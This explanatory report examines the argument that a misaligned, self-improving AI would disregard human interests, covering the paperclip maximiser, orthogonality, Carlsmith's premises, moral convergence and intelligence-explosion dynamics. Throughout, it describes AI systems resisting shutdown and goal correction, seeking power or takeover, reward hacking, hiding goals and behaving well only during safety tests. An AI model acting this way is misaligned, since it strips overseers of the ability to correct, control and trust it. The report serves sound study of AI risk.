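# Would a misaligned, self-improving AI disregard human interests? The argument, the replies, and the effect of competition

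## What the argument says and where it came from

Since the 1960s, researchers have asked what would happen if a machine became better than people at designing machines. One answer has become a standard argument for treating artificial intelligence (AI) as a danger to humanity as a whole. According to this argument, an AI system that could improve itself, and whose goals differed from ours, would pursue those goals whatever happened to people. It would have no reason to care about them and would treat them without malice, much as builders treat an anthill on the site of a new road.

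The argument has eminent supporters and persistent critics. The philosopher David Thorstad is one of the critics, but his paper *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that three pioneers of the field, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, have voiced serious concern. The argument has five linked steps. The brackets show which later sections test each one.

1. AI systems come to do the research and engineering that make them, or their successors, more capable, until they surpass people. (*What self-improvement changes*)
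2. The goals of these systems differ from ours, and greater intelligence does not close the gap. (*Whether greater intelligence brings concern for people*; *What tests and incidents with present AI systems show*)
3. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals all try to get them. (*Why systems with different goals would seek the same means*)
4. People are in the way, or depend on things the systems can use, and nothing in the systems' goals protects them. (*Whether an indifferent AI would harm people or spare them*; *What human treatment of other species shows*)
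5. Competition leaves too little time to find and correct the faulty goals. (*How a race between developers can reduce safety work*; *What companies and governments have done under competition*; *How competition among AI systems could push human interests aside*)

The argument ends with competition because that explains why nobody would have corrected the AI's goals beforehand. Self-improvement is also part of the explanation, since a system that gains ability quickly leaves its developers less time to notice a fault. Some steps matter more than others, and some careful versions of the argument barely rely on self-improvement.

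### The paperclip maximiser and the main terms

The usual illustration comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He imagined well-meaning programmers who make a serious mistake in designing a machine's goals. The machine vastly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field, and its top goal is to manufacture paperclips. It turns the Earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories.

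*Paperclip maximizer*, an entry on the reasoning and AI forum LessWrong, explains that the example works because no one is likely to build a machine to maximize paperclips, and because paperclips arouse no strong feelings, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. The goal is neither good nor wicked, so any harm has to come from how the machine pursues it.

The paperclip maximiser is an agent, meaning a system that uses a model of the world to plan how to achieve its objectives, and carries out those plans. This definition follows *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report Joseph Carlsmith wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He counts MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game in order to plan its moves, as an agent. A thermostat or a forest fire does not qualify. On his approach, a machine can be an agent whether or not it "really" has objectives, provided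 its behaviour is close enough to planning that describing it that way predicts what it does. Saying that the maximiser wants paperclips therefore means that it picks actions that, according to its model of the world, lead to more of them, whether or not it has feelings.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to achieve a final goal. The paperclip maximiser's final goal is to make paperclips, and its instrumental goals include getting steel, electricity and factories. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2016) gives the example of a machine whose goal is to play good chess. It can't play if it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, even if nobody programmed it to want to survive.

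"Misaligned" is harder to define, because authors use it differently. Some apply it to goals that are undesirable from a human point of view, while Carlsmith applies it to unintended behaviour that results from problems with a system's objectives. In this report, a misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its developers, or people generally, want it to have. All of these definitions are broad. Thorstad observes that a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would worry about it.

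He therefore describes two much stronger conditions that could support a forecast of disaster. In one, the system gives far too little weight to the harm of people losing power. In the other, it may give that harm considerable weight but values something else so strongly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the harm. A paperclip maximiser that valued human freedom at a billion paperclips would still trade it away for a billion and one. A little concern for people therefore doesn't protect them if the other goal has no upper limit and the system has the means to pursue it.

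Indifference, one of several kinds of misalignment, means giving no weight, positive or negative, to what happens to people. Bostrom also worried about a superintelligence that brings about a "false utopia", a world that looks desirable to us now but has permanently lost things essential to human flourishing. Such a machine would be misaligned but not indifferent, because it would be acting on a mistaken idea of what is good for us.

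Power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. In a takeover, AI systems gain effectively all of it without human consent. Disempowerment means that people have permanently lost control over their future, whether or not they die. A takeover would disempower people all at once, but they might also be disempowered gradually, by handing over one decision after another without anyone seizing power. Carlsmith does not assume that humans should keep power in all circumstances. He is concerned with AI systems taking power from people who can no longer control them.

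### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

An AI system that disregarded human interests could leave people in very different situations, and discussions of the subject often fail to distinguish them.

One is extinction. The paperclip maximiser strips the planet for raw material, or covers the farmland with factories, and everyone dies.

Another possible outcome is disempowerment without extinction. The maximiser controls industry, energy and weapons but leaves some people alive, perhaps because killing them would use more resources than it would free. They might live comfortably, but they could not make any change that reduced paperclip output, and their survival would depend on a calculation they could not influence.

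The system might also ignore people without harming them. For example, the maximiser could leave for the asteroid belt, where metal is plentiful and no one would oppose it, and people would continue to govern themselves.

Indifference is compatible with all of these outcomes. Which one follows depends on whether the system can use what people need, whether people can interfere with it, and how much it would lose by leaving them alone. An argument that an AI would not care about us is therefore only part of an argument that it would kill us. Likewise, showing that an indifferent AI would spare human lives would not show that people kept any say over their future.

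### The history of the argument

The mathematician Irving John Good introduced the idea of a self-improving machine to the literature, and he presented it as good for humanity. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; copyright 1965) opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good defined such a machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control."

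Good said little about that proviso. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University, took it up in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay he wrote for a symposium sponsored by NASA. He complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of his own idea. Vinge argued that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He raised physical extinction as one possibility and thought it might not be the most frightening one.

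Vinge also expected the economic and military advantages of automation to be so great that a law against it would merely ensure that someone else achieved it first. He argued that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it less able than an unrestricted rival, so human competition would favour the more dangerous design. Much of the later debate about races between developers elaborates on these remarks. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, but this estimate is less secure because it rested largely on trends in computer hardware.

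In 2003, Bostrom gave the paperclip example and explained why a mistake in a machine's goals would be hard to undo. An agent judges every option, including changing its goals, by the goals it has at the time. A machine that wants paperclips will expect fewer of them if it comes to want something else, so it will resist the change. Bostrom also used this reasoning to reassure readers that a machine that starts out friendly has no reason to give up its friendliness, just as a true friend would not choose to become someone who wished you harm. The outcome therefore depends on the machine's initial goals. He still thought the overall risk would be smallest if people built superintelligence, with great care, as soon as possible, partly because it could help with other dangers.

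Two works published in 2008 gave the argument most of its present form. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend, among other things, to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers explicitly counteracted these tendencies. His opening example was a chess-playing robot, and the argument shifted concern from bizarre goals to ordinary ones like this.

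The other was a chapter by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for the volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Yudkowsky (2008) emphasised indifference. An AI with sufficiently advanced technology could rearrange matter on an enormous scale, which would kill people unless it took them into account when deciding how. It would neither love nor hate us, but it could use our atoms for something else. He later restated the point in economic terms in a numbered challenge to the economist Bryan Caplan, arguing that leaving people alive has an opportunity cost for a paperclip maximiser. Caplan (2016) accepted that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest of the challenge's opening statement too full of jargon to be sure whether he agreed. A person can therefore accept that intelligence does not guarantee concern for people without accepting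 the whole argument.

Bostrom's 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will* separated two claims that earlier writers had tended to mix. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that many different final goals make the same instrumental goals useful. If both are true, a brilliant AI could have making paperclips as its only final goal, and it would be dangerous because of the instrumental goals it adopted along the way. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* developed the case at length and gave reasons to think that machines could far surpass us. For instance, a neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while the processors of the time ran at about two billion cycles a second.

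In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Russell considered goals that people might actually give a machine. In a passage that Thorstad quotes, someone asks a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and within weeks it has induced tumours in every living person to run medical trials. In this example, a good but incompletely stated goal leads to the same disregard for people as a pointless one. Russell also compared our position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends on a more intelligent species.

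The 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, makes a flat prediction of what Vinge had listed as one possibility. Its recommendation is the reverse of the one in Good's opening sentence, although its picture of a machine that designs better machines is much the same as his.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith gives the most careful modern version of the argument. He breaks it into six premises, each assuming the earlier ones are true, and asks whether all six will hold by 2070. The labels for the premises come from Thorstad.

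1. (Possibility) It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy, engineering or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. And their models of the world are good enough to show what gaining or keeping power would bring about.
2. (Incentives) There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
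3. (Alignment Difficulty) It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
4. (Power-Seeking) Some of the deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways and with serious effects, which Carlsmith illustrates as more than $1 trillion of damage in total.
5. (Disempowerment) This grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power.
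6. (Catastrophe) That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Because each premise is conditional on the earlier ones, the probability of the whole argument is the product of the six probabilities. Carlsmith put Possibility at about 65 per cent and the whole argument at about 5 per cent, which implies roughly 8 per cent for the other five premises together. In May 2022 he raised his estimate for the whole argument to more than 10 per cent. He describes these estimates as subjective and highly unstable, and they are best read as a record of one careful author's doubts. An advantage of the format is that critics must say which premise fails. For example, someone might accept the first five premises but reject Catastrophe, arguing that our successors could be wiser and more numerous than we are.

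Carlsmith's argument relies less than the five-link chain on self-improvement and very rapid gains in ability, and it does not assume that a single system comes to dominate the world. He also tries to avoid treating AI systems as expected-utility maximisers, which always choose the option whose outcomes, weighted by their probability, score highest by their own goals. The paperclip maximiser is such an agent. If Carlsmith is right that the worry holds without this assumption, pointing out that real systems are messier than the paperclip maximiser is not enough to refute it.

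He focuses on power-seeking because it distinguishes this danger from an ordinary accident. Contamination from a nuclear meltdown is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread or to defeat the people containing it. A capable agent with a reason to keep its power would try to do both. A faulty system that didn't seek power could still cause great harm, but people would have a much better chance of noticing the problem and stopping it before it reached everyone. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which restates Carlsmith's premises as separate claims, adds the precondition that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. A system with that knowledge might recognise a safety test and behave well only while the test lasted.

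Whether a misaligned AI would disregard human interests depends on two of the six premises, Alignment Difficulty and Power-Seeking. As Thorstad points out, the usual defence of Power-Seeking is that power is valuable to agents with many different goals, and the usual defence of Alignment Difficulty is that it is hard to find useful goals for which power would not be valuable. Both defences appeal to instrumental convergence. Thorstad accepts that power would help with many goals, but denies that the leading arguments show that AI systems would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. If he is right, both premises lose their main support. Alignment Difficulty would also be weaker if sufficiently intelligent systems came to care about people of their own accord.

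## Whether greater intelligence brings concern for people

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. It is the standard reason for not relying on greater intelligence to bring concern for people. If intelligence did bring such concern, a paperclip maximiser would give up its goal of making paperclips as it became superintelligent, and misalignment would correct itself.

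### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that an agent of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis. He allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to become unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

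Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He does not include wisdom. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except for pain on future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. Parfit argued that this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be superb at planning, which is what makes an agent powerful.

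He supports the thesis by pointing out that all the intelligent beings we know come from the same evolutionary process, which makes it easy to mistake our own motives for features of intelligence itself. Even an alien would probably care about food, injury or its offspring, since it too would have evolved. An artificial mind need not care about any of these, and its only goal might be to count the grains of sand on a beach.

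Bostrom also draws on David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn everything about right and wrong without wanting anything new. But the thesis could still hold if Hume was wrong. A machine might have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or it might become extremely intelligent without ever forming beliefs that motivate it. It might even work so differently from us that it had nothing we would recognise as beliefs and desires.

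### Possible goals and likely goals

These are arguments about what is possible. Bostrom notes that the thesis concerns logical possibility, and that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence any particular goal would be easy in practice. Readers have often taken it to imply much more. *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates three claims:

- A highly intelligent system with alien goals is possible.
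- There is a substantial chance that the systems people actually build will have such goals.
- Intelligence and goals are unrelated, so knowing how intelligent a system is tells you nothing about what it wants.

The post describes a small poll in which 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have little or no relationship. The poll's wording may have misled some of them, since 10 of 13 respondents to a differently worded poll chose answers about what is possible.

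The confusion matters because the claim of no relationship supports a much gloomier forecast. If only a tiny share of possible goals are compatible with human survival, a superintelligence with a randomly chosen goal would almost certainly be dangerous. The post quotes Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, asking why we should expect to hit such a small target without a specific reason. One answer is that developers do not pick goals at random, and nearly all of them want a system that is safe for people. The post also suggests that modelling social behaviour might require some real sense of social responsibility, but gives no estimate of how likely this is.

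*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives a more modest version of the thesis, which fits Bostrom's arguments better. On this version, training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. Developers would have to make the system care about people, and how hard that would be is a separate question.

Bostrom thought it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than to build one with human-like values. That was a reasonable guess in 2012, when many researchers imagined programmers writing a machine's goals by hand. It is less convincing for language models, which learn human concepts, including moral ones, from large amounts of text before developers train them to behave in particular ways.

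### Whether a superintelligence would reconsider its goals

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The forecast that superintelligent AI will escape human control is about general intelligence, the kind people have, but much more of it. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. Müller and Cannon accept each claim in its own sense, but the two claims then don't form a valid argument, so they ask whether one sense could work for both.

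Suppose "intelligence" means general intelligence. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, and ethics is one of those domains. People can reflect on their goals and change them. Someone who grew up wanting only to count sand could come to see that other things matter more, and a superintelligence should be at least as capable of this.

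Now suppose that "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence. A chess program can already beat any person, but it is harmless because it considers nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to take into account, for example, that it cannot win if someone switches it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that could reason that far beyond its task would not also consider whether the task was worth doing. They think it would be arbitrary if a Go program could work out that killing everyone would improve its chances of winning, but never that some things matter more than winning at Go.

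The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligence could have all these thoughts. He replies, following Bostrom, that an agent judges any change of goal by the goal it already has. A paperclip maximiser wondering whether preserving ecosystems was a better goal would compare the two by how many paperclips each would lead to, and would nearly always keep its old goal.

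The Go program is in the same position. It can evaluate the claim that killing everyone has negative utility, other things being equal. But if utility means the number of games won, the claim is false, because killing people without changing that number has zero utility. Häggström compares it to the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept either claim, because both are false.

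He does describe one way to change the maximiser's goal. A more powerful AI threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser agrees, the other AI will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The maximiser accepts because this leads to more paperclips, not because of any moral insight.

Häggström's reply depends on the system having a definite final goal by which it judges everything else. He admits that this is somewhat circular, since critics doubt that a superintelligence could keep such a goal. People don't seem to work this way, which Häggström attributes to confusion. He says we don't know what our final goals are, or whether we have any, so we try out different ones and other people influence us. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024),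 suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody gives up after reflection.

An AI system that learned from human writing might be as unsure of its goals as we are of ours, and reflection could then change them. But this would not be enough to make it care about people. Reflection leads some people to give up their prejudices and others to find better arguments for them. We would need a reason to think reflection always leads to concern for people before expecting every superintelligence to have it.

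### The case for moral convergence

Moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks about them, offers a reason to think greater intelligence might bring concern for people. *Against Coercion* (2026) compares moral truths with mathematical ones and concludes that, if both are real in the same sense, there is a decent chance that humans and AI would come to share moral values.

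The case that greater intelligence brings concern for people is stronger than it may first appear. A machine able to take over the world would have to be extremely good at mathematics, physics and psychology. It would discover truths in these subjects that its makers never taught it and correct some of their mistakes. If there are also truths about ethics, it would be strange for the machine to fail at that subject alone. Once it understood that suffering is bad and paperclips are worthless, it would have a reason to change what it was doing.

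Some supporters also cite evidence from humans. Dung reports the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great twentieth-century scientists supported the Nazis. This is weak evidence about machines, because those scientists had human emotions and a human upbringing as well as high intelligence.

Dung also discusses a more specific proposal by the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggests that learning what matters morally and learning about the world may depend on each other. Railton points to the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, developers could not easily build a highly capable system without moral sensitivity, because removing it would damage the system's other abilities. This would make an immoral superintelligence less likely, though Railton does not claim it would make one impossible.

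In a related argument, *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) claims that intelligence can't realistically be completely separated from values, because perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms survive and flourish. At most, this shows that an intelligent system will have some values of its own, which need not include concern for people. For example, a tiger's intelligence also comes with values, but they don't protect people.

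Moral realism would not be enough by itself either. Häggström points out that any sufficiently intelligent agent would also have to be able to discover the moral truths, and any agent that knew them would have to be moved to act on them. Philosophers call this second requirement moral internalism. Häggström is sceptical of the whole combination, which he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of philosophers who work on the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both. The real figure is probably lower, because realists are, in Dung's view, more likely than others to reject internalism.

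Dung argues that even a strong form of internalism would not protect us. He gives the example of an amoralist professor of ethics who writes excellent papers and gives good advice, but feels no motivation to do what is right. Strong internalists accept that such a professor could exist, but deny that he is making a sincere moral judgement when he calls something wrong. They would have to say the same of an AI system that declared killing wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, but this would not make the system any less dangerous.

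A realist could answer that a system incapable of sincere moral judgement would lack an important kind of knowledge, and so would not be superintelligent. That may be true by definition, but it doesn't remove the danger. Bostrom observes that an agent might lack whatever faculty full moral understanding requires and still be excellent at planning. The realist therefore needs a claim like Railton's, that a system without this faculty would also plan badly. That claim is empirical, and the evidence from psychopaths concerns human brains, so it may not apply to AI.

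Even a machine that always did what was right might not spare us. Häggström recalls Bostrom's suggestion in *Superintelligence* that if the right thing to do were to create as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence would have a moral reason to turn all matter, including our brains, into whatever produced the most pleasure per kilogram. As a compromise, Bostrom suggested keeping the Milky Way for people and giving over almost all the rest of the accessible universe to producing pleasure.

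### How training can instil the wrong goal

If developers cannot count on intelligence to produce concern for people, they have to produce it through training. A common method is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually comes to repeat highly rewarded behaviour more often. Dung sees this as practical support for the orthogonality thesis, because developers can train a system to excel at earning almost any reward, however pointless. Some systems that played video games for points learned to collect them by going round in circles endlessly. Dung leaves open whether training on a pointless reward could also produce the wide range of abilities a superintelligence would need.

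Training can go wrong in two ways. One is reward mis-specification, in which developers reward the wrong thing. They usually can't measure exactly what they want, so they reward something measurable that tends to accompany it. The system then finds a way to get the measurable thing without doing what the developers wanted. Thorstad cites an experiment in which an agent that was supposed to water tomatoes was rewarded for having as few dry tomatoes as possible in view. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering.

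In goal misgeneralisation, developers reward the right thing, but the system still learns the wrong goal. This can happen when two goals lead to the same behaviour during training and so earn the same reward. For example, researchers trained an agent to open chests, for which it needed keys. An agent that valued keys for their own sake would also do well during training. When the researchers moved the agent to a place with plenty of keys, it went on collecting them and ignored the chests.

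Fixing the tomato agent required a better reward, while fixing the chest-opening agent required more varied training, including situations in which collecting more keys did not mean opening more chests. In both cases, someone has to notice the problem first. Thorstad accepts that this may be difficult, because researchers still struggle to interpret what happens inside advanced systems, and a system with dangerous goals would have a reason to hide them.

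### How wrong the goals would have to be

Thorstad argues that forecasts of disaster depend on a far more serious fault than an agent's hoarding keys, which nobody would expect to cause a catastrophe. The fault could be "catastrophic underweighting", his name for giving far too little weight to human disempowerment, or "rapid swamping", in which the system's other goals outweigh its concern about disempowerment.

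Suppose a well-designed system would count human disempowerment as a loss of a million points. An indifferent system would count it as zero, and a system that counted it as a loss of ten would be catastrophically underweighting it. Rapid swamping could happen even in a system that counted it as a million, if the system valued cures for diseases at a thousand points each and could find two thousand of them by taking control. Developers could prevent underweighting by teaching the system how much disempowerment matters, but to prevent swamping they would also have to limit the total value its other goals could reach.

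Thorstad doubts that ordinary training faults would grow this large. He sees no reason to assume that programmers would have to reduce human values to a simple formula for a superintelligent system, though a disastrous reward is easy to imagine if they did. He also expects misgeneralisation to become rarer and milder as systems train in a wider range of situations. A system that has learned from text on nearly every subject is less likely to confuse keys with chests than an agent that has seen little else.

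Rory Svarc, a researcher at Arb Research, makes a similar point in *Defending Alignment*, a commentary on a paper that forecasts human destruction by AI. He describes an experiment by Rohin Shah and colleagues in which a language model learned to evaluate algebraic expressions by asking for the values of unknown variables. When there were no unknowns, it still asked a question before answering. Shah and colleagues warned that they had designed many of their examples to show misgeneralisation, so the examples are weak evidence of how often it happens in practice. Svarc adds that the goals of more capable systems might become more varied and might include deferring to people or avoiding violence, though he admits this is speculation.

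These systems had no power to do harm, so the fact that they did none is less reassuring than it seems. The tomato agent gave no weight to human disempowerment, which is catastrophic underweighting by Thorstad's definition, but it could affect only tomatoes. The better reason for optimism is that language models, unlike the tomato agent, have a concept of a person.

### Understanding morality and caring about it

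The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, whose 2023 work Thorstad cites, build on this difference. They argue that language models show a consistently high degree of moral understanding, and are therefore much less likely to exploit a badly worded instruction. Thorstad tested this on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best available. He told it to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, as in the disaster Russell imagined. The model refused, explaining that its goal would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm, a moral limit that Thorstad had left out of the instruction.

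*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) uses science fiction to test and improve the behaviour of robots. It concludes that its data challenge the orthogonality thesis, because systems that approach general intelligence also seem to acquire common sense, which would make the paperclip scenario unlikely.

But these results mainly show what a system understands, while the thesis is about what it wants. Dung points out that a superintelligence could give the best answers to moral questions and still have no wish to act on them. A system that cared about people would refuse to give them tumours, as GPT-4o did, but so would one that had merely learned to produce answers people approve of. Refusing in a conversation also doesn't require the system to give up anything. A later section examines better evidence, from tests in which models can act and good behaviour gets in the way of a goal.

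Moral understanding is still useful to developers. Nobody could have taught the tomato agent to care about people, because it had no concept of them. A language model already has the concept, so developers can refer to human welfare directly in its instructions and reward it for taking welfare into account. This makes a system less likely to do terrible harm because it has misunderstood what people want. It gives much less protection against a system that understands what people want but has learned to pursue something else. Such a system could use its knowledge of morality to work out which answers would satisfy its testers.

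## What self-improvement changes

Developers who discover that a system has learned the wrong goal can usually retrain it, as they could with the agent that hoarded keys. Self-improvement makes retraining less reliable because it widens the gap in ability between the system and its supervisors and leaves them less time to find the fault. It may also give the system a reason to protect its current goals, even if they are faulty.

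Self-improvement includes an AI system writing training software or running experiments for its successor, as well as a program rewriting its own code. We can't count on this process to repair bad goals. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that AIs that can improve themselves probably will, but not necessarily in ways we would like.

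### The feedback loop in numbers

Suppose the first doubling of an AI system's capability takes 12 months. What happens next depends on whether each later doubling takes more or less time than the one before.

| Each doubling takes | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 times as long as the last | 8.4 months | about 2 weeks | about 39 months |
| as long as the last | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
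| 1.2 times as long as the last | 14.4 months | about 5 years | about 26 years |

Ten doublings make the system about a thousand times as capable. In the fastest case, the first five take 33 months and the last five take less than six. The final three take just over two months. If developers began a three-month safety investigation at the start of those three, the system would be more than eight times as capable by the time they finished. In the slowest case, AI still helps to improve AI at every step, but each doubling gives people more time to respond than the one before.

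Which case holds depends on how much a more capable system speeds up research and how much harder the next improvement is to find. Suppose every doubling of capability also doubles the speed of research. If the next doubling requires 1.4 times as much work as the last one, it will take 1.4 ÷ 2 = 0.7 times as long, but if it requires 2.4 times as much work, it will take 1.2 times as long.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses this comparison as a "reproduction number", a term more often used for epidemics. When the number is above one, small improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. This isn't tied to a particular level of capability, and it can begin before anyone sees progress accelerate, as in the example above, where the first year looks the same in all three cases. Rapid progress doesn't prove that self-improvement is compounding, because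 it can also have other causes, such as higher spending.

### Thorstad's objections to an intelligence explosion

The singularity hypothesis holds that self-improving systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this requires growth to be sustained as well as fast. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence first doubles after seven and a half months, reaches a thousand times its starting level shortly before the end of month 18, and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that a period of rapid growth is not enough. He cites a 1960 model that extrapolated the population trend of its day to an infinite number of people by 2026. By 2019, the United Nations expected the population to level off at around 11 billion.

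His next objection is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, chip makers kept doubling the capacity of their hardware every two years, but their research productivity fell eighteenfold, so they had to spend far more to do it. Thorstad argues that AIs doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem, whoever is working on it.

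Bottlenecks are another obstacle. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest is unchanged, the whole process runs only ten times as fast. An AI system might write software in seconds and still wait months for a chip factory. Hardware also has physical limits. More densely packed circuits need more energy and can overheat, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

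Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration in which exponential increases in computing power led only to linear improvements. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. But this objection depends on how improvement is measured. On the usual chess rating scale, each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning.

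Thorstad also finds the positive arguments for an intelligence explosion weak. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that the computing pioneer Alan Turing had only slightly more design ability than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the start of the field, when the easy discoveries were still available. Bostrom models the rate of AI improvement as the design effort going into AI divided by the difficulty of improving it, and gives reasons to expect the difficulty to stay low. One is that the first computer emulation of a human brain would be easy to refine, though he concedes that these refinements might soon bring diminishing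 returns.

These objections are strong against a thousandfold rise within weeks but much weaker against smaller gains. Thorstad grants that diminishing returns may not be a severe obstacle to research that goes only a little beyond present knowledge. A bottleneck that limits the speed-up to tenfold would still allow ten years of research in one. Or suppose that each doubling of capability takes 0.7 times as long as the last until the fourth, and that each later one takes 1.2 times as long as the last. Ten doublings then take about six and a half years instead of 39 months, but the first four still take only 30 months and make the system sixteen times as capable. If its supervisors were already struggling to check its work, that could be enough to leave them unable to keep up.

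### How strong the loop is now

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate whether AI research has become self-sustaining. Tom Cunningham works at METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, and most of his co-authors are at universities. In their models, acceleration depends on the product of the elasticities around each feedback loop. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another changes by one per cent.

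Suppose a 10 per cent improvement in AI raises research output by 5 per cent, and this extra output improves AI by 4 per cent. The elasticities are 0.5 and 0.8, and their product is 0.4. The 10 per cent improvement leads to another of 4 per cent, then one of 1.6 per cent, and the improvements soon fade out. If the product were 1.2, the same improvement would lead to one of 12 per cent, then one of 14.4 per cent, and the improvements would keep growing.

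Cunningham and colleagues conclude from a back-of-the-envelope calculation that the loops are not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger. They also think it possible that AI systems will become better at AI research benchmarks without becoming better at a wide range of economically valuable work. In that case, a laboratory could see rapid gains on its own tests while the gap between AI and people in areas such as negotiation or strategy hardly changed.

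The share of a company's research that AI performs is a poor substitute for this calculation. If AI did nine-tenths of the work ten times as fast as people, and people did the rest at their old speed, the research would go only about five times as fast overall. The gain would be smaller still if researchers had to wait for computing time. When a company reports this figure itself, outsiders also have to trust how it decides which work counts as the AI's. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* suggests more informative measurements, including how well improvements carry over to successor systems, how long each development cycle lasts and how quickly further progress gets harder.

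### Why a self-improving system would guard its goals

Having time to notice a wrong goal helps only if people can still correct it. Omohundro argued that a self-improving system would resist correction. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture, he explained that a change to a system's own software affects everything it does afterwards. A faster algorithm would keep helping it, but a change that subtly alters its goals could make it keep working against its present ones. The system therefore has a reason to study itself, state its goals clearly and protect them before it changes anything. He gave the example of an agent that loves books until an arsonist persuades it to burn them.

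Omohundro thought that a system locked out of its own code would still find a way to improve itself if doing so served its goals, perhaps by building another agent to do the work. He thought it would also find a way around a revulsion to changing itself, if developers gave it one.

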